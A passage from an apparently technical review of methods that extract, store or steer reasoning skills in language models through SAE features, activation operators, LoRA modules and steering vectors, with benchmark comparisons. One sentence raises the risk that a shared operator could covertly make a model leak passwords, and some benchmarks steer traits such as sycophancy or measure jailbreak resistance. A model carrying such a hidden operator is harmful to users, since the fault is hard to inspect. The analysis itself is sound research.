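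RISE is more exposed to the objection because it uses the activation of a single token for each step, and its steering acts on the opening word. The labels do little to answer the objection. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple keyword list, with entries such as "Wait", "verify" and "another way", agreed with language-model judges on more than 85% of steps. They present this as a sign that the labels are reliable, but it also means that their counts of reflection steps may largely be counts of certain words.

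The best evidence that averaging helps comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*. They trained several SAEs of the same size on the same billion tokens of text. Some encoded single tokens, and others encoded averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. For each of five kinds of reasoning, they found the feature that detected it best, then tested that feature on rewritten passages.

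For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the usual cue, while "Please wait by the entrance" has the cue but no backtracking. On passages that kept the backtracking but lost the cue words, an SAE trained on averages detected 66%, while both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. The averaged SAE also mostly did not respond to passages that had the cues without the reasoning. On the original passages, however, one of the token-level SAEs performed best, as one would expect if cue words usually accompany reasoning.

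This suggests that Ma and colleagues' objection applies more to token-level SAEs than to SAEs in general. It also supports averaging activations, as AutoSkill does over whole solutions. But Wang and colleagues' SAEs have 65,536 features, and their passages are mostly longer than a sentence, so Venhoff and colleagues' categories would still need to pass the same test. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) instead uses an SAE whose encoder reads a reasoning step together with the steps before it, and whose decoder rebuilds the step with those earlier steps available. The features then need to hold only what the new step adds.

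### Stability across random seeds

Because SAE features vary between training runs, another run might produce a different list of skills. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this by pairing up the features of two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 30% of features were shared for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features on a much smaller model.

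Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, but the other run had no close match for it. Each run therefore seems to find only some of the features that people could interpret.

Venhoff and colleagues' small SAEs look far more stable. They trained the 15-feature SAE for ORZ-7B with five different seeds. Between pairs of runs, an average of 93.3% of the features had a match with a cosine above 0.7, with a range of 80% to 100%. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller SAEs share more of their features.

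However, the matching test may be too easy. Venhoff and colleagues mention elsewhere that features within one of their SAEs tend to have cosines near 1 with each other. If that is true of this SAE, even wrongly paired features would often pass the threshold of 0.7. The average cosine between matched features was 0.886, so the features can't all be nearly parallel, but reporting how often mismatched pairs pass would show whether the test is too easy. The cue-word objection also still applies to stable features, because a feature that detects "wait" could appear in every run.

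In large SAEs, unstable features may be less important than stable ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also had more to do with spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

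This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that the 50 most important features in GPT-2 were less reproducible than random ones. Both results can be correct, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of features, which would rarely include many of the top 50. They also found that the unstable features together span nearly the same subspace in every run, although each run divides it up differently. A claim about the whole subspace is therefore safer than a claim about one unstable feature.

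The features an SAE finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the features closely matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens still reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference. A list of skills taken from an SAE might therefore change with more training data, even if the SAE already reconstructs activations well.

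## Storing a task skill as activations instead of a prompt

A text skill in the prompt can influence a model's answers only through the activations it produces, so in principle a developer could record those activations once and then leave out the text. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try this in *KV-Skill*. They store a skill as an operator, a set of matrices outside the model that the frozen model reads as it generates. The skill takes up no room in the context window, and developers can load or remove it without changing the weights.

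This isn't a model-native skill in Kang and colleagues' sense, because its content comes from a written document or from a reward for correct answers. But it makes it possible to compare the same instructions as text and as activations, a comparison missing from the AutoSkill experiments.

### How the model reads an operator

Qwen3.5-4B, the small open model in most of the experiments, reads the operator at four layers. At each of them the operator has m slots, and each slot pairs a key u with a value w. A trained interface turns the current activation h into a query q, compares the query with every key, and adds up the values in proportion to the match:

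q = normalise(A · normalise(h))

r = (1/√m) Σ (uᵢ·q)wᵢ, summed over the slots

h' = h + γgBr

The matrices A and B map between the model's activations and the skill's. The number γ sets the size of the change at that layer, and g is a gate that depends on h.

Suppose there are two slots. The first has (1, 0) as both its key and its value, and the second has (0.6, 0.8) as both. The query (1, 0) has dot products of 1 and 0.6 with the two keys, so r is about (0.96, 0.34). The query (0, 1) has dot products of 0 and 0.8, so r is about (0.34, 0.45). AutoSkill would add the same vector in both cases. The calculation resembles attention, except that a slot whose key has a negative dot product with the query pushes the activation away from that slot's value.

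Han and colleagues build operators in two ways. For a text-derived operator, the model reads the skill document once. Its activation for each token of the document, normalised, becomes both the key and the value of one slot. These stay fixed, and training changes only the interface, which has about 13 million numbers and serves nine skills. The training loss is

L = KL(p_text ‖ p_KV) + ½ CE(p_KV, y) + 0.3Ω

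The first term penalises differences between the model's predictions with the operator and its predictions with the text in the prompt. The second penalises a low probability for the correct answer y, and the third keeps the change to the activations small.

A reward-learned operator can be trained without a document. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and trains the keys, the values and a smaller interface together, about 1.3 million numbers in all. The operator has 32 slots of 256 numbers each, and the model reads the same slots at all four layers. Training can start from scratch or from a text skill.

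### Results on LiveMath

The largest gains are on LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions about theorems in advanced mathematics. It has only 35 training questions and 124 test questions.

| Skill given to Qwen3.5-4B | LiveMath accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.3 |
| Original text skill | 33.1 |
| Optimised text skill (SkillOpt) | 52.0 |
| Trained virtual tokens (SoftSkill) | 64.5 |
| KV-Skill, derived from the optimised text | 77.2 |
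| KV-Skill, learned from reward, from scratch | 75.6 |
| KV-Skill, learned from reward, starting from text | 79.0 |

*SkillOpt* (2026) improves a text skill by having a language model read graded attempts at the task and edit the skill. The method keeps only edits that raise the score on validation questions. With GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex program, the resulting skills beat human-written ones on all five tests reported.

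SoftSkill, by Tao, Teng and colleagues (2026), replaces the skill document with 32 vectors that the model receives in place of word embeddings. The vectors start as the embeddings of the skill's first 32 tokens, and training adjusts them to make the correct answers more likely. On LiveMath, the model scored 64.5 with the vectors in the part of the prompt reserved for a skill and 50.0 with them at the beginning.

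The main evidence for storing skills as activations is that the same document scored 52.0 as prompt text and 77.2 as an operator on the activations. Using both scored 76.6, so adding the text to the prompt did not improve the result. On gpt-oss-20b, another open model, the optimised text scored 24.2 and its operator 65.3.

However, the scores for Qwen3.5-4B don't all come from the same set-up. Han and colleagues seem to have taken the 52.0 and 64.5 from Tao and colleagues, whose unaided model scored 22.4. Han and colleagues' own unaided model scored 32.3, and they let it finish every answer. If this explains the ten-point difference, the optimised text might also score higher in Han and colleagues' set-up, though probably not by 25 points.

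### What training on the answers explains

The second term of the loss is a more serious problem for the comparison because it trains the interface directly on correct answers to LiveMath questions, while the model that reads the optimised text gets no training. Some or all of the 25 points could therefore come from this training rather than from storing the skill as activations.

Han and colleagues reply that the baselines learn from the same answers and still score lower. SkillOpt uses the answers to grade attempts, and SoftSkill trains on them with the same kind of loss. But SkillOpt edits a document after seeing some grades, which is a much weaker form of training than adjusting 13 million numbers. SoftSkill is a closer comparison, though it adjusts only about 82,000 numbers.

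Another test kept the interface fixed and swapped the operator. On LiveMath, an operator for the wrong task scored 36.3 and a random one 25.4, so the interface alone hasn't learned to answer the questions. However, its training on LiveMath questions always used the LiveMath operator. The operator could therefore be acting as a label that identifies the task, regardless of the document's content.

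A third control addresses this by training a separate interface for each operator, but Han and colleagues ran it only on SearchQA, which tests question answering from retrieved passages. The interface scored 71.7 with no operator, 71.0 with the LiveMath operator, 73.0 with one made from random tokens and 77.3 with the right one. The document seems to help, but the right operator beat the random one by 13 questions out of 300. The unaided model scores 68.1, so roughly half of the gain seems not to depend on a relevant document.

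*Learning to Decide, Not to Reason* (Li and Chen, 2026) considerably weakens the case on LiveMath. Li and Chen trained an operator called DecSteer on only the correct answers to the same 35 questions, without a skill document or reinforcement learning. DecSteer has a quarter as many parameters as the reward-learned KV-Skill. It scored 80.9, or 79.6 without adjusting its strength for the test, while Han and colleagues' released reward-learned operator scored 78.2 when Li and Chen ran it. Training on answers can therefore produce the whole LiveMath gain without any text to convert.

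Han and colleagues had also trained their compact operator by imitation, but it scored only 20.2. Li and Chen attribute this to the operator's initial values. KV-Skill's values start at zero so that the operator has no effect at first. The change to the activation is a product that includes these values, so at the first step the loss has no gradient with respect to A and B, the largest matrices. DecSteer instead sets its output matrix to zero, and training updates that matrix from the first step. This can't be the whole explanation, because Li and Chen's own version of KV-Skill's operator, trained by imitation, raised Llama-3.2-3B from 16.9 to 66.1.

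### What the model learns on LiveMath

Surprisingly, 35 answers can teach a small model this much advanced mathematics. DecSteer also cut the median answer from 3,685 tokens to six, too few for a written argument.

The optimised skill for LiveMath contains one procedure, which is to rank the options by how strong a theorem each one states and check the exact conditions. Han and colleagues call LiveMath a threshold task because accuracy jumps once a model applies this procedure. The procedure may work partly because of how the wrong options were written, in which case a model could follow it without working out the mathematics.

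Li and Chen's data give some support to this suspicion. The unaided model failed 53 of the 124 problems in all eight of its attempts. DecSteer solved 43 of these, or 81%, which is about the same as its success rate on the other 71. If DecSteer improved the model's mathematical reasoning, it would probably do worse on the problems that the unaided model found hardest. Li and Chen instead interpret the 43 problems as evidence that the operator supplies answers that the model could not reach on its own.

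DecSteer also scored 79.0 on problems released in the three months from April 2026, after its training data ended, compared with 25.4 for the unaided model. So it hasn't memorised the answers, but a pattern in how the options are written could carry over to new problems. Giving the model the options without the question would show how much of the score depends on such a pattern. Prompting the model to answer directly raised its score from 23.4 to 38.7, so part of the gain is available without training.

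### One direction per layer

A text-derived operator can have hundreds of slots at each layer, but it hardly needs them. After training, Han and colleagues used singular value decomposition to reduce the operator to a single direction at each of the four layers. The read then becomes

r = c(u·q)w

with u and w pointing the same way and c a constant. This is steering along one direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation.

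| Version with one direction per layer | LiveMath accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random direction, change of the same size | 26.6 |
| Right direction, fixed strength | 54.8 |
| Right direction, strength set by the query | 79.8 |

The full operator from the same training run also scored 79.8. The direction matters, and so does adjusting the strength, as in Hsu and colleagues' experiments. AutoSkill's vectors are fixed, which may be one reason they gained so little.

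The 25-point gap probably exaggerates the weakness of fixed steering, because Han and colleagues fixed the strength of a direction they had trained with variable strength. When they used reinforcement learning to train fixed vectors from the start, the vectors scored 69.3.

The direction also depends on the document. Replacing the optimised skill with the original one, while keeping the same interface, lowered the score from 79.8 to 66.9. That is still twice what the original document achieved as text, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on SkillOpt's improvements to the wording.

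### Operators, LoRA and bias vectors under the same reward

To separate the effect of the operator from that of the training method, Han and colleagues trained several alternatives with the same reward and the same number of steps. All of these started from scratch:

| What was trained | Numbers trained | Qwen3.5-4B, LiveMath | Qwen3.5-4B, SearchQA | Qwen3.6-35B, LiveMath | Qwen3.6-35B, SearchQA |
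|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-Skill operator | 1.1–1.3 million | 75.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 82.8 |
| LoRA | 1.0–1.4 million | 78.6 | 75.3 | 52.7 | 80.8 |
| Larger LoRA | 3.1 million | 66.9 | 76.0 | – | – |
| Virtual tokens | 1.1–1.3 million | 59.7 | 74.0 | 28.8 | 73.2 |
| Bias vectors at four layers | 10,200 | 69.3 | 78.9 | – | – |

On LiveMath, LoRA scored highest with the smaller model, by three points, and KV-Skill scored highest with the larger one, by 20 points. The three-point lead is well within the variation between training runs. LoRA's three runs on the larger model also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points. LoRA scored 62.9 on that model when it was trained to imitate correct answers, so the reinforcement learning probably went badly in that setting.

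LoRA's results vary widely elsewhere too. Doubling its size on the smaller model lowered its LiveMath score by 12 points. When trained by imitation on the same model and scored on the same test, it got 19.4 in Han and colleagues' experiments and 58.9 in Tao and colleagues'. Li and Chen quote 80.7 as KV-Skill's published score for reward-trained LoRA, so Han and colleagues have probably revised that number. Differences this large between runs of one method make it hard to rank methods that score within a few points of each other.

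The bias vectors in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* perform remarkably well for their size. Sinii and colleagues trained one for each layer by rewarding correct final answers.

| Trained and tested on | Model | Original | Bias vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
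| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors match full fine-tuning on GSM8K and come within two points of it on MATH. On the models without instruction training, they fall about five to seven points short of full fine-tuning in most cases, and LoRA closes most of that gap.

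Sinii and colleagues conclude that the vectors only amplify reasoning skills the models already had. But the original Llama scores 1.1% on GSM8K mainly because it doesn't give its answer in the required box, so much of the rise to 70.4% may come from learning the format. The instruction-trained model is a better test, and it still gains 18 points on MATH, far more than the 1.7 points from AutoSkill's steering.

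The models and training differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. But for Llama, Sinii and colleagues trained exactly as many numbers as AutoSkill adds. A vector of this shape can therefore do much more than AutoSkill's did, if one is willing to spend the compute to find it with reinforcement learning.

### General questions and agent tasks

The text-derived operators didn't help with general questions, even though Han and colleagues trained the interface on a skill for each test. On Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy fell from 80.7 to 79.3 on CommonsenseQA and from 90.6 to 88.7 on OpenBookQA, small changes that could be due to chance. On gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 81.6 to 71.8 on CommonsenseQA and from 94.6 to 82.3 on OpenBookQA. Part of that loss may come from running the model at its lowest reasoning effort in these tests. With the reward-learned operators, both models stayed within a point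 of their unaided accuracy.

Agent tasks gave mixed results on Qwen3.5-4B. Here are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Test | No skill | Optimised text | KV-Skill, reward-learned from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (searching office documents) | 14.5 | 29.7 | 37.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 9.3 | 23.9 | 25.8 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 30.6 | 81.3 | 42.3 |

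On ALFWorld, the text prompt works far better than the activations. An agent there may take dozens of steps and gets a reward only at the end, so it is hard to tell which steps led to it. Han and colleagues reached 69.4 by imitating successful runs instead, which suggests that the training signal is a bigger problem than the operator.

Tao and colleagues found something similar with SoftSkill on Qwen3.6-35B. The model completed 79.1% of ALFWorld tasks with the text skill and 71.6% with the virtual tokens. On SpreadsheetBench, it scored 28.2 with the virtual tokens, well below its scores with the text skill (52.5) and with no skill (39.6).

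### Turning text skills into weights

Another option is to convert a text skill into a LoRA module, most simply by training one module for each skill, as in *Skill-to-LoRA*. A language model reads the skill, then writes requests that call for it and answers that follow it. The LoRA module is trained to produce those answers without the skill in the prompt.

With these modules, Qwen3.6-27B passed 65 of 210 software tasks, compared with 59 without any skill and 54 with the full skill text in the prompt. The six-task gain over no skill could easily be chance. The 11-task gain over the full text is slightly stronger evidence, and it suggests that long instructions can distract a model from the task.

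*LatentSkill* (2026) avoids a separate training run for each skill. It trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to turn a document into a LoRA module in one pass. The hypernetwork is first trained on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub to produce a module that lets the frozen model reproduce each document. It is then trained on 737 successful agent runs by OpenAI's o3.

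| Method, with Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Skill text in the prompt | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| Skill text, after fine-tuning on the same runs | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Separate LoRA for each skill | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| LatentSkill | 74.3 | 69.4 |

The third row is the kind of control that Han and colleagues' LiveMath comparison needs. The model in that row receives both the skill text and the training, and LatentSkill still beats it by about 18 to 21 points. On question answering with a search tool, LatentSkill beats the skill text by only three points.

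A good score still doesn't show that the module contains the skill. *SKILL2STEER* (Li and Chen, 2026) tested this with a similar hypernetwork that changes the activations instead of the weights. On 1,500 single-step search questions, the model scored 38.5 without a skill, 46.6 with the correct one and 47.9 with a skill from an unrelated domain. Averaging nine skills into one gave 47.1. In a check on 600 questions, a random change of the same size did no better than no change. LoRA modules behaved the same way.

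The hypernetwork seems to have learned to produce one useful habit in the model when given almost any document. Before the change, the model often answered from memory and wrote about 2,200 characters per step. Afterwards, it searched first 99.9% of the time and wrote about 45 characters per step. The correct skill would encourage this habit too, so a higher score alone doesn't show whether the improvement came from the habit or from the document's content.

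SKILL2STEER scored 37.9 overall on seven search tests, compared with 35.6 for LatentSkill. This lead depends on removing SKILL2STEER's change to the activations after the first search on harder questions, which require longer reasoning. When the change stayed in place throughout, SKILL2STEER scored 35.7.

In *KV-Skill*, an operator for the wrong task did much worse, and in *Skill-to-LoRA*, loading the wrong module also reduced performance. The tasks may explain the difference, since different search questions benefit from the same habit, while setting up a particular software tool requires details that only the right skill contains. Li and Chen tested one kind of task on one model, and say the document may matter more where skills differ in factual content.

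### Costs and inspection

Removing a skill's text from the prompt often saves little computation. Adding the text of the LiveMath skill to a 512-token question more than doubles the computation before the first token of the answer. But many programs cache the activations for a prompt's opening, and the text then takes about as much computation as a text-derived operator. Reading the operator also makes generation about 6.5% slower.

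The operator also takes more storage. The LiveMath skill is a 3-kilobyte text file, while a full text-derived operator takes 40 megabytes. The version with one direction per layer takes only 20 kilobytes, plus 53 megabytes for the interface that all skills share. A text-derived operator works only with the model that produced it, whereas any model can use the text file.

A person can also read a document before trusting it. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) points out that a skill stored in weights is much harder to check, and tries to recover the original document from a LoRA module. Operators are also hard to check. If someone shared an operator that made a model leak passwords, a user could find out only by testing the model or analysing the operator's numbers.

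### Using activations to improve the text

Rep2Skill, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), keeps the skill as text and uses activations only to find where it needs revision. An agent's failed run may contain 30 steps, and you can't tell from the final result which of them went wrong. Rep2Skill looks for steps where the model's activations differ from those in successful runs.

First, the agent attempts each task four times. For every step t, Rep2Skill averages the activations at layer 24 and uses PCA to reduce them to 64 numbers, zₜ. A small network trained on successful runs predicts these numbers from the earlier steps, and the prediction error gives the step a score:

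cₜ = |zₜ − ẑₜ|²

The agent's own language model then reads the whole run with the highest-scoring steps marked. It writes down what seems to have gone wrong and revises the skill. The revision stays only if it improves results on validation tasks.

In one run, the agent kept searching cabinets for a clean mug until it ran out of steps. An editor given only the text recommended searching more thoroughly, and the agent failed again. Rep2Skill marked the repeated cabinet searches, and the revised skill included an instruction to try countertops, drawers and the sink after searching all the cabinets. The agent then found the mug in the sink and finished in eight steps.

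| Skill | ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| Best text-only method | 47.3 | 62.2 |
| Rep2Skill | 58.2 | 69.9 |

The results are averages over three runs. Rep2Skill also had the highest success rates on WebShop, a simulated online shop, but they were low, at 16.3% and 23.3%. The best alternatives reached 13.7% and 18.7%.

The smaller model's ALFWorld score fell from 58.2 to 50.8 when the activation signal was removed but the editor still saw all four attempts at each task. This doesn't show whether the signal marks the right steps, because asking a small model to concentrate on a few steps could improve its feedback even if those steps were random. Zhang and colleagues don't report a control with randomly chosen steps.

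One test used labels from GPT-6 Astra to check whether the scores identify steps that made no progress. The activation score correctly ranked a random pair of steps, one with progress and one without, about 59% of the time. Given only the text, Qwen3-4B did no better than chance, but it reached 84% when it also received a written interpretation of the activation scores. The activations alone are therefore a weak signal, and most of the improvement appears only when the model combines them with the text.

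A stronger editor might help more than the activations do. In Rep2Skill's experiments, the agent's own model must edit the skill, and SkillOpt reaches 62.2 on ALFWorld with the 9B model. In Han and colleagues' experiments, where SkillOpt can use an outside model as the editor, it reaches 81.3 with the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so a useful test would be to give Rep2Skill's marked steps to a stronger editor and see whether they still improve the skill.

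## Benchmarks against prompting and fine-tuning

Most of the studies described so far test a new method on a few tasks that its developers chose. Benchmarks make the comparison fairer by giving every method the same targets and grader. Most benchmarks measure whether an answer expresses a requested concept, not whether a model solves more mathematics problems. But they also test written instructions and fine-tuning on examples of the target, two comparisons that AutoSkill's steering experiments mostly lack.

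### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared eight steering methods with prompting and three kinds of fine-tuning. The researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features and tried to make two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, work each concept into their answers to ordinary requests. Each concept had 144 examples, half of which expressed it, for computing a steering vector or fine-tuning the model. Prompting needed no examples, because a language model wrote the instruction from the concept's description.

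A language model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: how well it expresses the concept (C), how well it addresses the request (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that clearly expresses the concept and reads well, but is only loosely related to the request, has C = 2, F = 2 and I = 1. Its score is 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. If the answer ignored the request, the score would be zero, so a method can't score well by making the model write only about the concept.

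Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the requests and measured the score on the other half. They also tested how well most methods detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | – | 0.741 |
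| SFT | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning, though the supervised fine-tuning score covers only Gemma-2-2B and 20 concepts. Of the steering methods, only ReFT-r1 came close to fine-tuning. It trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the model express it. Prompting also benefited more from a larger model. Its average score rose from 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while difference of means stayed at 0.24.

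The linear probe detects concepts almost perfectly but is nearly useless for steering. Hsu and colleagues found directions that steered well but detected poorly. So if an AutoSkill direction recognised calculus well in new solutions, we could still infer little about whether adding it makes a model better at calculus.

### Broad and exact targets

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SteerEval, a benchmark that sorts its targets by how specific they are. A broad target might be to show enthusiasm, a more specific one to show it through celebratory emphasis, and the most specific to use the word "hooray". The benchmark has eight targets at each level in each of three areas: personality, sentiment and features of language. It uses the same harmonic mean as AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4.

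These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three areas:

| Method | Broad | More specific | Exact wording | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| RePS (trained vector) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 | 1.11 |

(The text of the paper gives slightly lower averages for the steering methods at the broad level than its own table does.)

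For broad targets, steering with a simple difference of means did as well as a prompt without worked examples. So did RePS, which learns a vector from pairs of better and worse answers. RePS also matched this kind of prompt on broad targets in the two other models tested, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But when the prompt included three worked examples, prompting scored about 0.3 points higher than steering in Qwen and 0.5 higher in Llama.

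Difference of means had almost no effect on exact wording. This is unsurprising, since a word that appears once in an answer has little influence on the average activation, and adding a vector at every token doesn't specify where the word should go. A prompt can name the word. Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain prompting's large lead on AxBench, where many concepts are narrow.

AutoSkill's poles, such as symbolic calculus, are broad targets, so the failures on exact wording matter little for it. PCA's result is more relevant, because PCA did much worse than difference of means even on broad targets. When there are examples of a known behaviour, averaging seems to find a better steering direction than looking for the largest variation.

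### Steering that imitates a prompt

If prompts work better than vectors, one could copy what a prompt does to the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, do this by generating an answer with a steering instruction in the prompt, then running the same answer through the model without the instruction. For each token t of the answer, the difference

Δₜ = hₜ(with the instruction) − hₜ(without it)

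is the change that the instruction makes. This change turned out to be very uneven, large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere.

Their method, PSR, keeps a single direction z but computes the strength separately for each token:

h' = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

The vector w and the number b determine which activations are steered. If w·h + b is 1.5 at one token and −0.3 at the next, steering adds 1.5αz to the first token's activation and nothing to the second's. Training uses only answers in which the instruction worked, and adjusts w, b and z so that the steered activations match those the instruction produced. S-PSR steers at one layer and A-PSR at all of them.

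On AxBench, A-PSR scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting at the same layer setting. It also outperformed prompting at producing three character traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) when the answers were equally coherent. On Qwen2.5-7B, the trait score was 83.9 with A-PSR and 71.6 with prompting. On two Llama models, A-PSR led by only about one point.

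Varying the strength by token only partly explains these results. With steering at one layer, switching from a constant to a varying strength raised the average trait score in Llama-3.1-8B from 50.1 to 74.7. With steering at all layers, the same change raised it from 91.3 to 96.4. AutoSkill steers at every layer, so using a constant strength may lower its scores less than the one-layer comparison suggests. However, Heyman and Vandeputte trained the vectors for all layers together, which AutoSkill does not do.

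Results were mixed on IFEval, where a program checks instructions about format:

| Model | Prompt | A-PSR | Prompt and S-PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

These versions learned to make the prompted answers more likely instead of matching the activations, and this worked better for most format instructions. Some instructions in the test contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector for "multiple sections" can't represent that number. When Heyman and Vandeputte left these instructions out, A-PSR beat prompting in three of the four models.

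The last column is the most useful result for a practitioner. Adding steering to a prompt raised accuracy by 7 to 24 points over the prompt alone, although coherence fell by up to six points out of 100. Combining the two doesn't always help. Han and colleagues gained nothing on LiveMath by adding the skill's text to its operator.

PSR learns by imitating an instruction, so it needs one that already works. It could strengthen a known behaviour or save space in the context window, but it can't discover behaviours that nobody has thought to ask for, and discovering those is the main attraction of AutoSkill.

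### Side effects of steering

AxBench checks only whether an answer stays relevant and fluent. A vector could pass both checks and still make a model worse at mathematics or more likely to help with a crime. SteerScope, a benchmark introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), covers such effects. It uses 15 measures to compare 23 methods, of which 19 steer activations, two use prompting, and two are fine-tuning methods (LoRA and SFT). Like AxBench, it uses Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and the same kind of concepts.

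One measure is how strongly the answers express the concept. Eleven others measure side effects, including losses in fluency, knowledge, easy mathematics problems and instruction following, along with changes in social bias, truthfulness, resistance to jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. For each of them, the side effect is

d = (score without steering − score with steering) / (range of the scale)

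with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. If fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on the two-point scale, d is 0.2. The composite side effect is the average of the eleven values.

Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, for example, raised concept expression more than prompting did, by 1.20 points out of 2 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one. But its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, meaning that the eleven measures got worse by an average of 11% and 12% of their range.

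Yang and colleagues tested whether this result depends on weighting the eleven measures equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and checked for each set whether any other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When all weightings were equally likely, no method did in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figures were 88.6% and 92.1%. So a user who cares about only one or two side effects might find a steering method that beats prompting on both concept expression and those side effects.

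Steering may still be useful when a user wants a stronger effect than the prompt gives and accepts some loss of relevance, but a blunter prompt can also strengthen the effect. On Gemma-2-9B, a fixed instruction to bring in the concept even where it makes no sense raised expression by 1.45 points, slightly more than A-PSR's 1.41 on the same requests. It also reduced relevance more, by 0.51 points compared with 0.20 for A-PSR.

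Prompting may have small side effects partly because a model can ignore an instruction that doesn't apply. For example, a model prompted to write about bridges has no room to mention them when it answers a multiple-choice question. A steering vector changes the activations whether or not the behaviour suits the task. For most users this is an advantage of prompting, since they want the behaviour only where it fits.

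At low strengths, some vectors improved scores on tests unrelated to their concept. In Gemma-2-2B, some slightly raised accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test, and the gain disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. AutoSkill's best steering result, a rise of 1.74 points in Pass@1, also came at a low strength. A small gain on a mathematics test is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a mathematical skill.

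### Fine-tuning, other languages and fewer examples

SteerScope also measures how well each effect carries over from English requests to the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives changes relative to the unsteered model. The last three columns use the harmonic mean, and "kept" is the gain in the four other languages divided by the gain in English.

| Model | Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Gain, English | Gain, other languages | Kept |
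|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SFT | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | PCA | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.03 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 95% |
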